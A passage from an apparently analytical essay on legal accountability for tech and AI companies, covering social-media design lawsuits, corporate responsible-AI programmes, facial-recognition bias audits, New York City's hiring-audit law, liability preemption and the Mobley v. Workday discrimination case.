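The First Amendment raises the same problem in a different form. In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law restricting "addictive" feeds for minors. Swift (2026), in *Google, TikTok, Meta lose bid to block California 'addictive feed' law*, reports the judge's view that a feed based on predictions of what will keep users engaged is not expressive. Davila compared such algorithms to a mirror. The Supreme Court had left this question open in the decision that *Anderson* relied on, where it declined to consider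 feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour.

Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* points out that Davila's order casts doubt on whether a platform that loses Section 230 immunity because its feed is its own speech gains First Amendment protection in return. If courts adopted both his view and *Anderson*, the same feed would count as the company's speech under Section 230 but not under the First Amendment. Platforms also take inconsistent positions, describing recommendations as other people's information when they invoke Section 230 and as their own expression when they invoke the First Amendment.

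### How strong was the evidence of causation?

K.G.M. had been exposed to domestic abuse as a young child, which can make mental illness more likely. Most children who use social media do not develop severe problems. Calvert quotes The Wall Street Journal's editorial board on both points. Meta has said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

K.G.M. had to show that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her injuries, but not that social media was the only cause or even the main one. A defendant is generally responsible for harming a vulnerable person even if a hardier one would have been fine. Kuhl agreed with Google that the issues were "undeniably complex" and left them to the jury. When she let the case go to trial, she described evidence including K.G.M.'s testimony and an expert's opinion that the features could cause such injuries. K.G.M.'s mother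 also supported the claim about warnings, saying she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known of the dangers.

This was enough for a jury to decide one woman's case, but it is weak evidence about teenagers in general. People are not very good at knowing what caused their own depression, and nobody could observe K.G.M. growing up with a version of Instagram that lacked endless scrolling. Excluding the content made causation harder to judge, because jurors had to separate harm caused by the features from harm caused by the posts those features delivered. Juries in car-crash cases also have to separate causes, but engineers can test a steering column in a controlled crash.

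Some critics object to the idea of addiction itself. The constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, whom Calvert also quotes, observes that novels and television series use cliffhangers to keep people coming back. Dickinson answers that a feed is closer to a slot machine that has a record of your favourite games, buzzes when your friends are playing and spins again unless you opt out. The comparison doesn't establish how compelling a product must be before its design is careless. K.G.M.'s age makes her case easier, since arguments about adults' responsibility for their own habits have little force against a child who began at six.

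### Will platforms suppress lawful speech?

Section 230's defenders worry most about how these lawsuits will affect people who took no part in them. R Street predicts that companies facing uncertain liability will recommend less, remove more borderline material and restrict controversial but lawful speech. Large companies can afford years of litigation, but a small forum may close or never open. Goldman adds that many communities benefit from social media and were not heard at the trial.

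In principle, the K.G.M. instruction should limit this pressure. A company gains nothing by deleting lawful posts, because the instruction bars jurors from blaming it for carrying them. It reduces its risk by adding stopping points, turning autoplay off by default or sending fewer notifications at night. Platformer argues that features like autoplay have almost no value to speech.

But companies respond to all the lawsuits they face, and not every court will give the same instruction. New Mexico also argued that Meta endangered children by encrypting Instagram messages so that only the sender and recipient could read them. In March 2026, while that case was before the jury, Meta said it would end encryption on Instagram and direct people to WhatsApp instead. Platformer welcomed the design verdicts but found this part of the case alarming. The timing does not prove that the lawsuit caused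 the decision. But encryption is a design feature that protects private speech, and calling it a defect could reduce adults' privacy as well as make children safer.

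## Did responsible AI programmes make companies more accountable?

Lawsuits over a product's design usually begin after someone has been harmed. From about 2016, technology companies promised to look for harms in their AI systems before release, and many set up "responsible AI" programmes to do this. Such a programme can improve a product without making the company accountable to anyone outside it.

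### What the promises required

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a body for discussing good practice. Companies then published lists of principles. Google published its list in June 2018, after thousands of employees had objected to its contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Employees could cite this pledge to their managers, but nobody outside Google could enforce it, and Google dropped it in February 2025.

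A published principle can have legal force if it makes a claim about what the company does, as Meta's statements did in New Mexico. But a company that says it values fairness has said very little that a court could find false.

Fairness toolkits let engineers measure whether a model treats groups differently. IBM's AI Fairness 360, released in 2018, offered more than 70 metrics for this, but they could not show how large a difference was too large. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. One recalled recommending a toolkit to engineers, who asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often no law set a threshold, so the company could choose its own or have none.

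Researchers at Google proposed model cards, short documents that state what a model is for, how its developer tested it and how well it works for different groups. A card is closer to a commitment than a principle is, because a developer that sells a model for a use its own card rules out can be expected to explain why. But the developer writes the card and can leave out bad results. The card can also work as a disclaimer. If the card lists hiring as an unsuitable use, the developer can point to it when a small firm builds a hiring tool on the model and the tool turns out to be biased.

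### Advice without authority

Companies also hired people to apply the principles. Ali and colleagues found that coworkers mostly welcomed these ethics staff, but that product managers controlled the budgets and launch dates. Ethics staff could recommend a delay but generally couldn't order one. One doctoral student had three bosses in three months while interning at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. He was supposed to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw anyone produce evidence that strong.

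Raising concerns could be personally risky. One man who had started the ethics work at his company left because he expected to become the whistle-blower if a problem surfaced near a launch, and he saw no protection for himself. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the interviews may leave out some of the people with the most to lose.

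Some of the staff coped by adopting a technical framing. One woman said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them "make a better product". This probably got more problems fixed. But a company can improve its product without admitting that it owed anybody the improvement, and it can stop when the quality seems good enough.

Google's best-known ethics researchers lost their jobs. In December 2020 managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. The company also said it had accepted Gebru's resignation, but she says it fired her. Two months later Google fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, accusing her of taking confidential files. Mitchell had been searching her own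 messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru.

Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts, though it kept a separate office that writes its responsible AI rules. That November, Meta split up its Responsible AI team, whose narrow focus on bias Hao had described, and moved most of its members to work on generative AI. Spreading ethics staff among product teams can be sensible, since Ali and colleagues' interviewees had most influence when they joined a project early, but it also makes the staff more dependent on the managers who set the deadlines. These companies needed no outside permission to make such changes, whereas a regulator would soon question a bank that dismissed its compliance staff.

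### What the teams changed

Some of these teams did influence their companies' products. In 2020 users noticed that Twitter's photo-cropping software seemed to favour white faces. The company's machine-learning ethics team tested it and published results in 2021 showing that it favoured white people over Black people by 4 percentage points, and women over men by 8. Engineers could have trained a better model to narrow these gaps, but the team concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures and persuaded Twitter to largely stop using the software. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed almost the whole team about a week later.

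Microsoft's internal rules had a similar effect in June 2022, when the company announced it would stop offering software that guesses a person's gender, age or emotional state from a photograph.

Written advice that managers ignore can still matter later, because plaintiffs could use it in court. Platformer reported that members of Microsoft's ethics and society team had written a memo warning that the company's image generator could damage artists' livelihoods. The legal risk from memos like this may be one reason such teams are hard to keep.

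### Was bias the wrong problem?

Some critics thought that even an effective programme would address the wrong problem. In *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Powles and Nissenbaum objected in 2018 to the search for measurable versions of fairness. They argued that bias is a social problem, so treating it as a computational one obscures its causes. Reducing bias in a system could also do harm. If a facial recognition system works badly on women of colour, engineers can add more of their faces to the training data, but this makes the system more effective for surveilling them. Like Selbst and colleagues, Powles and Nissenbaum worried that nobody would ask whether a company should build the system at all.

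In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab, made the harsher charge that technology companies had promoted and funded talk of ethics to avoid legally enforceable limits. On this account, companies welcome voluntary principles and tolerate laws that require technical adjustments, but oppose laws that ban a profitable use. In 2019, San Francisco banned its agencies from using facial recognition. Microsoft meanwhile lobbied for a Washington State law that would allow the technology but require testing. Washington passed such a law in 2020, sponsored by a senator who also worked for Microsoft.

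The Washington law had some substance, since it also required police to get a warrant for most continuous surveillance. Ochigame shows who paid for the research more convincingly than what effect the funding had. Ochigame treats the Media Lab as a partner in the industry's strategy, but it was also where Joy Buolamwini began the study that embarrassed three of the companies selling facial recognition.

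### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that classifies faces as male or female. The companies tested were Microsoft, where Gebru was then working, IBM, and Megvii, the Chinese company that sells Face++. The researchers collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled them by gender and skin type, and submitted them to each service as an ordinary customer could.

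Microsoft's software correctly classified the gender of about 94% of the faces, but it made no mistakes about lighter-skinned men and was wrong about more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. According to *Gender Shades*, darker-skinned women made up 21% of the photographs but at least 61% of each service's errors. Poor photographs from some African parliaments could have explained part of this, so the researchers looked separately at South Africa, whose photographs were consistently clear, and found much the same pattern.

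*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Wrong answers (%) | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | not tested | 0.0 |
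| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | not tested | 0.0 |

All three companies named in the first audit had improved a great deal, while the other two, Amazon and Kairos, had results like those of the named companies before the audit. We can't tell how fast Amazon and Kairos were improving, because nobody had tested them in 2017. But Microsoft and IBM referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, and IBM released its version only 66 days after receiving the results. I think the audit very probably caused much of the improvement.

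It worked partly because the researchers treated bias as a software flaw. They borrowed a procedure from computer security, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the company privately, gives it time to respond and then publishes. Here the technical framing made it harder for companies to avoid responsibility, because a named company could not easily say that the problem was social or too complex to fix once a competitor had nearly fixed it.

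The outside measurement also checked the companies' own claims. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its new version, compared with 17% in the follow-up audit. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while the auditors counted every answer. Both figures could be right, but a customer who used every answer would get an error rate closer to the auditors' figure.

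The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected to the press coverage of the follow-up because the audits tested gender classification, whereas facial recognition identifies a particular person (ITIF, 2019). This was a fair criticism of some headlines. Later that year, though, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of them for matching one face with another. Many of these gave false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The concern therefore applied to recognition too, although a company that fixed its gender classifier had not necessarily fixed its face matching.

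### Should companies sell it at all?

IBM's next step illustrated Powles and Nissenbaum's worry. To help researchers reduce bias in facial analysis, it released a dataset of about a million faces from photographs on Flickr. The photographers had allowed others to reuse their pictures, but the people in them had not agreed to help train facial recognition. While trying to reduce a bias that outsiders could measure, IBM had created a consent problem that error rates would not reveal.

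The companies eventually limited sales to the police. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the facial recognition market and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police departments without a federal law. Amazon paused police use of its service, Rekognition, for a year, hoping to give Congress time to write rules (Fortune, 2020). Civil rights groups and Amazon shareholders had already cited *Gender Shades* in their campaigns, so the audit contributed to these decisions. But accuracy can't have been the whole reason, because Microsoft had almost closed its measured gap two years earlier and still limited its sales.

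Congress did not pass a law, and Amazon extended its pause on police use of its facial recognition software indefinitely in 2021, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). A campaigner told the Daily Dot that Amazon "could change its mind tomorrow". The company could also sell to other agencies without ending the pause, and Computer Weekly reports that it later defended supplying Rekognition to the FBI.

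In November 2026 The Guardian reported on leaked documents indicating that another customer, an Israeli military department, uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians in early 2024 for analysis with Rekognition, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. The documents do not establish whether the software determined any arrest or what accuracy the department required. Amazon's cloud division replied that it cannot see what customers do with its services. This may well be true, and most customers would want it to be, but it means Amazon cannot easily check whether customers follow its rules. *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition* (Saunders, 2026) reports that a group of Amazon workers started a petition to end such sales. More accurate software would not satisfy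 them and might strengthen their objection.

Legislators can decide directly whether a technology may be used. Maung (2026) reports in *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition* that the county passed its ban in May 2026, after the supermarket chain Wegmans disclosed that it used the technology. Kimery (2026) reports in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* that members of Congress have revived a bill that would require federal agencies to have explicit authorisation for biometric systems. A company could have set similar limits through its responsible AI programme, as Twitter did over cropping, but nothing required it to consider them.

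### The algorithm that predicted costs

Facial analysis was fairly easy to audit, because anyone could buy access and everyone agreed on what a wrong answer was. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined an algorithm that was harder to audit. American hospitals used it to find patients who would benefit from extra help with complex conditions. It scored patients by predicting how much their care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more to treat.

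Black patients in the United States often receive less care than white patients who are equally ill, so less is spent on them. For example, two hypothetical patients might have the same illnesses, but one's care costs $9,000 a year and the other's costs $7,200 because she sees fewer specialists. A model that uses cost to measure need will rank the second patient as needing less help, even if it predicts both costs perfectly.

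The researchers examined the records of nearly 50,000 patients at one large hospital. Among patients whose scores were high enough that the hospital automatically considered them for extra help, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients in this group from about 18% to 47%.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The problem was that somebody had chosen cost as a stand-in for need, which was convenient because insurers already record costs, while illness is harder to measure. The technical investigation therefore led back to a human decision, which critics of technical framing usually say such investigations fail to do.

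The developer confirmed the result on a national dataset of 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to test a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, and this reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The study did not name the company, but news reports identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. New York's regulators asked UnitedHealth to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the tool did not discriminate. Optum called the findings misleading because the cost score was only one of several pieces of information doctors had. UnitedHealth has since defended nH Predict in much the same way.

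Obermeyer and colleagues needed both patients' medical records and their scores, which few outsiders can get. Their fix would give a limited number of places to sicker patients, but it would not create more places or explain why hospitals spent less on Black patients.

In *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), Xiao, Zou and colleagues classified what followed 1,060 AI incidents in a public database. The company or other organisation responsible made some statement in 51% of cases. Only 6% of cases mentioned compensation, and 4% ended with the withdrawal of a product or feature. These last two figures are rough, because a language model did most of the classifying and was right about 87% of the time on a sample, and because the database relies on press reports, which miss private settlements. Still, the gap is so wide that companies very probably make statements much more often than they pay compensation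 or withdraw a product.

### From responsible AI to AI safety

After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, companies began to talk less about responsible AI and more about AI safety, a field that has focused particularly on whether people can control very capable systems. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, noted that companies were reportedly investing in this research while cutting teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that a narrow focus on human extinction sidelines engineers with experience of making other systems safe. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 complains that people who fear AI and people who promote it both keep attention on the technology and away from those who build and sell it.

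*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of what companies research. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading AI companies and six American universities. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas of risk in real use, such as medicine, misinformation and copyright. After dividing credit for joint papers, they found that 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with any of these areas. The companies' safety research concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Research on ethics and bias came almost entirely from universities.

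The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, not just those on safety. By the same count, about 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities', though the two groups studied different subjects within that area.

| Papers, after dividing credit | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Accuracy, such as false statements and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
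| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

Accuracy made up about twice as large a share of the companies' papers as of the universities', and misinformation about a third as large a share. One would expect this if companies mostly study the faults their customers complain about. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that treats the model itself as the source of danger, but their count can't separate the effects of the two. It also misses relevant papers that use other words and anything companies don't publish. Universities have no product to protect, so their low figure suggests that part of the problem is access, since academics can't easily study how people use a chatbot if only the company has the records.

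There is some direct evidence that attention to extreme risks displaces other work. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But experiments on the public have found no such displacement. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This is good evidence about how readers react, but only weak evidence about company budgets, because money a company spends on one team is not available for another.

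The treatment of safety teams also suggests that they did not simply replace ethics teams. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. One of them said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Strauss and colleagues also found very little corporate research on the safety of AI agents, a topic that concerns people on both sides of the argument. Commercial pressure explains these facts better than a preference for distant risks.

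The turn to safety brought a kind of promise that most responsible AI programmes had lacked. From 2023, several leading developers published frameworks that describe dangerous capabilities and state what the company will do if a model reaches them, which can include not releasing it. The frameworks therefore raise the question that Powles and Nissenbaum thought bias research avoided, though only for the most extreme harms. At first the frameworks were voluntary, and companies could rewrite them. In 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish one. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, including for not following their own framework.

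## Do audits and technical standards add to legal liability or replace it?

Many newer AI laws, like California's law on safety frameworks, require companies to test, audit or document a system in advance. They often leave it unclear what an injured person can do if the test was poor or the company ignored the result.

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski calls such laws risk regulation in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) and argues that treating a harm as a risk is a choice with consequences. For example, if a hiring tool screens out disabled applicants who could do the job, one of them could sue for discrimination, and a court would have to decide whether the employer or the developer was at fault. A regulator who treats the same rejections as a risk would look at the tool's results across all applicants and ask for a better tool. This may well improve the tool, but it doesn't determine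 who wronged the applicant.

Kaminski argues that risk regulation tends to fall into the "solutionism trap" that Selbst and colleagues described, because it tries to fix a technology and seldom asks whether people should use it at all. It can also make policy decisions look technical. When American regulators had to convert the results of animal tests into safe limits for people, they settled on a factor of 100. They were partly deciding how cautious to be, although the number looks scientific. Setting a threshold for "fairness" in an AI system requires even more of this kind of judgment. Risk regulation also seldom compensates anyone, and without lawsuits regulators lose a source of information about what goes wrong.

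Kaminski, who has also argued for regulating AI in advance, sets out the case for it fairly. Someone harmed by an AI system may never find out, and proving causation is expensive when nobody can easily explain what the system did. A regulator can demand a safer design without establishing who caused which injury, and the change protects people who would never have sued. Required tests also leave records, which can help an injured person show what the company knew. The objection about compensation is therefore serious if regulation replaces lawsuits, but much weaker if people can still sue.

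### New York City's hiring audits

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides it by the highest share for any group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. Auditors do the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex, but they don't have to examine age or disability.

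American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though not as proof of it. The New York law sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied, and, as Xiao and colleagues point out, the law does not require it to correct the disparity. The city instead relied on publicity, expecting applicants to avoid employers with biased tools and so encourage employers to choose fairer ones.

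This could work only if applicants could find the audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for them in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice about their tools, and only 11 had posted both. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so other employers may behave differently. But Gerchick and colleagues (2025) also found few audits. Those they could find up to November 2024 covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

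The researchers could not tell whether nearly every employer had broken the law, because a missing audit could also mean that an employer had no tool the law covers. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, for instance because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Two employers could therefore use the same model, and only one of them might need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said it did not apply to them.

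The published audits looked surprisingly good, with only nine of their 386 ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall short of 0.8. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private, possibly on their lawyers' advice. The law gave employers with the worst results the strongest reason to hide them. By the researchers' calculation, failing to publish could cost at most $547,500 a year in fines, while a bad result could help rejected applicants bring a discrimination case worth far more.

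In December 2025 the New York state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The department relied on complaints to start investigations, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

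New York's experience is weak evidence against risk regulation in general, because the city required employers to measure a risk but not to reduce it. Some regulators can do more. One that licenses medicines, for example, can refuse to let a company sell a drug. But the New York law does illustrate Kaminski's concern about hidden policy choices, because the city left the hardest question, how much disparity is too much, to other laws and to whoever read the audits.

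### A floor, evidence or a shield

Whether a standard adds to liability or replaces it depends on what happens when a company meets the standard and someone still gets hurt. If the standard is only a minimum, the injured person can argue that reasonable care required more. Courts may also treat compliance with the same standard as evidence of care, which jurors can weigh against the other evidence. But if compliance is a complete defense, it ends the claim, and no jury considers whether the company should have done better.

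Under California's rules on automated hiring, which took effect in October 2025, a court hearing a discrimination case can consider whether the employer tested its tool for bias, how good the tests were and what the employer did about the results. Finding a disparity and ignoring it could therefore hurt the employer's case, whereas in New York the employer would have complied by publishing the result.

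It isn't always obvious whether a standard will add to liability or replace it. After *Larsen*, the federal car safety standards seemed to set only a minimum, because the 1966 Act behind them preserved ordinary injury claims. In 1992, Alexis Geier drove her 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington, D.C. She was seriously injured despite wearing her seat belt, and she argued that the car was defective because it had no driver's airbag.

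In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), Honda argued that it had followed the federal standard. For the 1987 model year, the Department of Transportation had required manufacturers to fit airbags or other automatic restraints in only about a tenth of their cars, with the share rising later. The Supreme Court ruled for Honda by five votes to four. The majority found that the department had deliberately chosen to phase in a mixture of devices, partly to keep costs down and partly because it feared a public backlash. A verdict that every such car needed an airbag would have frustrated that plan, and the federal law's clause preserving injury claims did not protect a claim that conflicted with a federal objective. Although an airbag was an obvious candidate for a reasonable alternative design, the ruling prevented a jury from deciding whether Honda should have fitted one.

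The four dissenters thought the majority had let a minimum standard protect manufacturers from liability without clear authority from Congress. The court later limited the ruling's effect on claimants in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). A minivan passenger had died wearing a lap belt without a shoulder strap, a design the federal standard allowed for her seat. The court let her family sue because giving manufacturers a choice of belt had not been an important aim of the standard. A standard therefore does not block a claim merely because it permits the design in question.

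Kaminski cites *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) as another example of regulation that blocks lawsuits. A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device after a full safety review, and the Supreme Court held that this barred his claims under state law. The Court had earlier allowed claims over a device that the FDA had cleared mainly because it resembled an older one. It noted that the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on a full review, on average, and 20 on the simpler process. This distinction makes some sense. If a public body has studied a danger closely and decided how to deal with it, a jury has less reason to decide again, although the patient still goes uncompensated.

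### European standards and American safe harbours

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail. A developer does not have to follow these standards, but if it does, regulators must presume that its system meets the legal requirements they cover.

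Writing about a draft of the Act, Kaminski objected that relying on technical standards puts contested policy decisions in the hands of private organisations. An engineer on a standards committee may be well qualified to decide how to measure a hiring tool's error rate, but it is less clear why the committee should decide what rate is acceptable for disabled applicants. The defence is that legislators could hardly write and update such details themselves, and that the Commission can refuse to recognise a standard it considers inadequate.

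The Act's timetable shows how heavily it depends on these standards. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and EU lawmakers then postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The rules will now apply to hiring tools and other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as toys from 2 August 2028.

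Following a harmonised standard gives a company some protection from regulators, but it does not exempt the company from liability to people its product injures. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume that a product was defective, but following a standard creates no presumption that the product was safe. The directive excuses a company if the law forced it to make the product defective, but this would rarely apply to a harmonised standard, because the company was free to do something safer. Compliance would still be useful evidence, and a judge who knows little about AI might give it a lot of weight.

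Some American proposals would go much further. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would create a safe harbour for developers of AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. A developer would be immune from claims over a tool's errors if it published a model card and the main instructions that govern the model's behaviour, and told professionals about the tool's known failures and limits. It would have to keep these documents up to date, and would lose its immunity if it acted recklessly or dishonestly. The professional would remain liable for malpractice.

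Suppose the developer of the invented dosing system sold it to doctors instead of patients. The developer could leave out the pharmacist's check and document that the system sometimes recommends dangerous doses. If a doctor then missed one, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. The bill's supporters reasonably answer that doctors already use imperfect tools and can judge them better if developers are honest about the flaws. Developers might also disclose more if disclosure did not help people sue them. But the company in *Riegel* had earned its protection by submitting its device to a regulator that could reject it, whereas the RISE Act would not require any public body to decide that the tool was safe enough.

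Texas's 2025 AI law, which only the state attorney general can enforce, takes a milder approach. It gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided the company substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risks, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Kaminski notes that the institute did not see it as its role to decide how much risk is acceptable, so a company can follow the framework without reaching any particular level of safety. The defence does at least reward companies for looking for problems.

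A narrower safe harbour might have helped in New York. No federal body had promised to protect employers that published an audit under the city's law, so publishing could expose them to a federal discrimination claim. The city could not have offered that protection, but Congress could. For instance, it could bar claimants from using a published audit as evidence only if the employer corrected the disparity within a year. Applicants would lose some evidence but might get fairer tools.

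### When testing helps the claimant

Employers fear their own test results because of how American discrimination law works. Under Title VII, the main federal law on discrimination at work, a hiring practice can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate. The applicant first shows that the practice has a disparate impact, meaning it disproportionately excludes people who share a characteristic such as race or sex. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would have served its needs.

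This resembles the search for a reasonable alternative design in product liability, but alternatives are often easier to find in machine learning because developers usually train many versions of a model before choosing one. Versions that are equally accurate overall can make mistakes about different people. In this invented example, an employer considers 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

| Invented example | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women | New hires who perform well |
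|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in use | 40% | 30% | 0.75 | 70% |
| Alternative model | 37% | 33% | 0.89 | 70% |

Both models advance 700 people, and the people hired perform equally well. An auditor in New York would report only the 0.75. The alternative model is far more useful to a rejected woman, because it undermines the employer's claim that it needed the model in use. If the developer had trained the alternative and set it aside, its own records could be evidence that a fairer choice was available. Emily Black and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies should have a legal duty to search for such models.

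In practice, choosing a less discriminatory model usually involves a trade-off. Upstart, an American company that uses AI to assess borrowers, agreed to let a law firm monitor its lending model for discrimination. The law firm found a less discriminatory version, but the two sides could not agree on whether Upstart should adopt it, because they differed on how much accuracy the company could reasonably be expected to give up. As Kaminski observes, people also disagree about whether equal treatment means ignoring group differences or correcting for them, and no test can settle that disagreement.

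The federal government has largely withdrawn from such cases. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to stop using the disparate-impact theory to enforce civil rights laws. Private claimants can still use it, so their lawsuits have become more important.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched of these lawsuits is against Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023 for race, age and disability discrimination.

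Workday argued that it only supplied software and that employers made the decisions. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to sue Workday as the employers' agent. In a passage quoted in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024), she reasoned that a spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly did take part, by rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The law firm Epstein Becker Green also quotes Lin's warning against an "artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers", which could let employers weaken discrimination law by handing their decisions to software.

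In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Lin rejected this argument, though HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had accepted it. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday could still win this argument later, which would defeat the largest part of the case.

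Evidence that a less discriminatory model was available would be most useful for the race claims. It would help less with the age claim because, under *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), an employer can defend such a claim by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a fairer method was available. New York's audits would have helped little with the age claim either, since they don't test for age bias.

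The applicants tried to find out what Workday's own bias tests had shown, but on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could keep the data secret. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it, the tests were done to obtain legal advice, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. Mentioning the testing in a public fact sheet did not waive the privilege.

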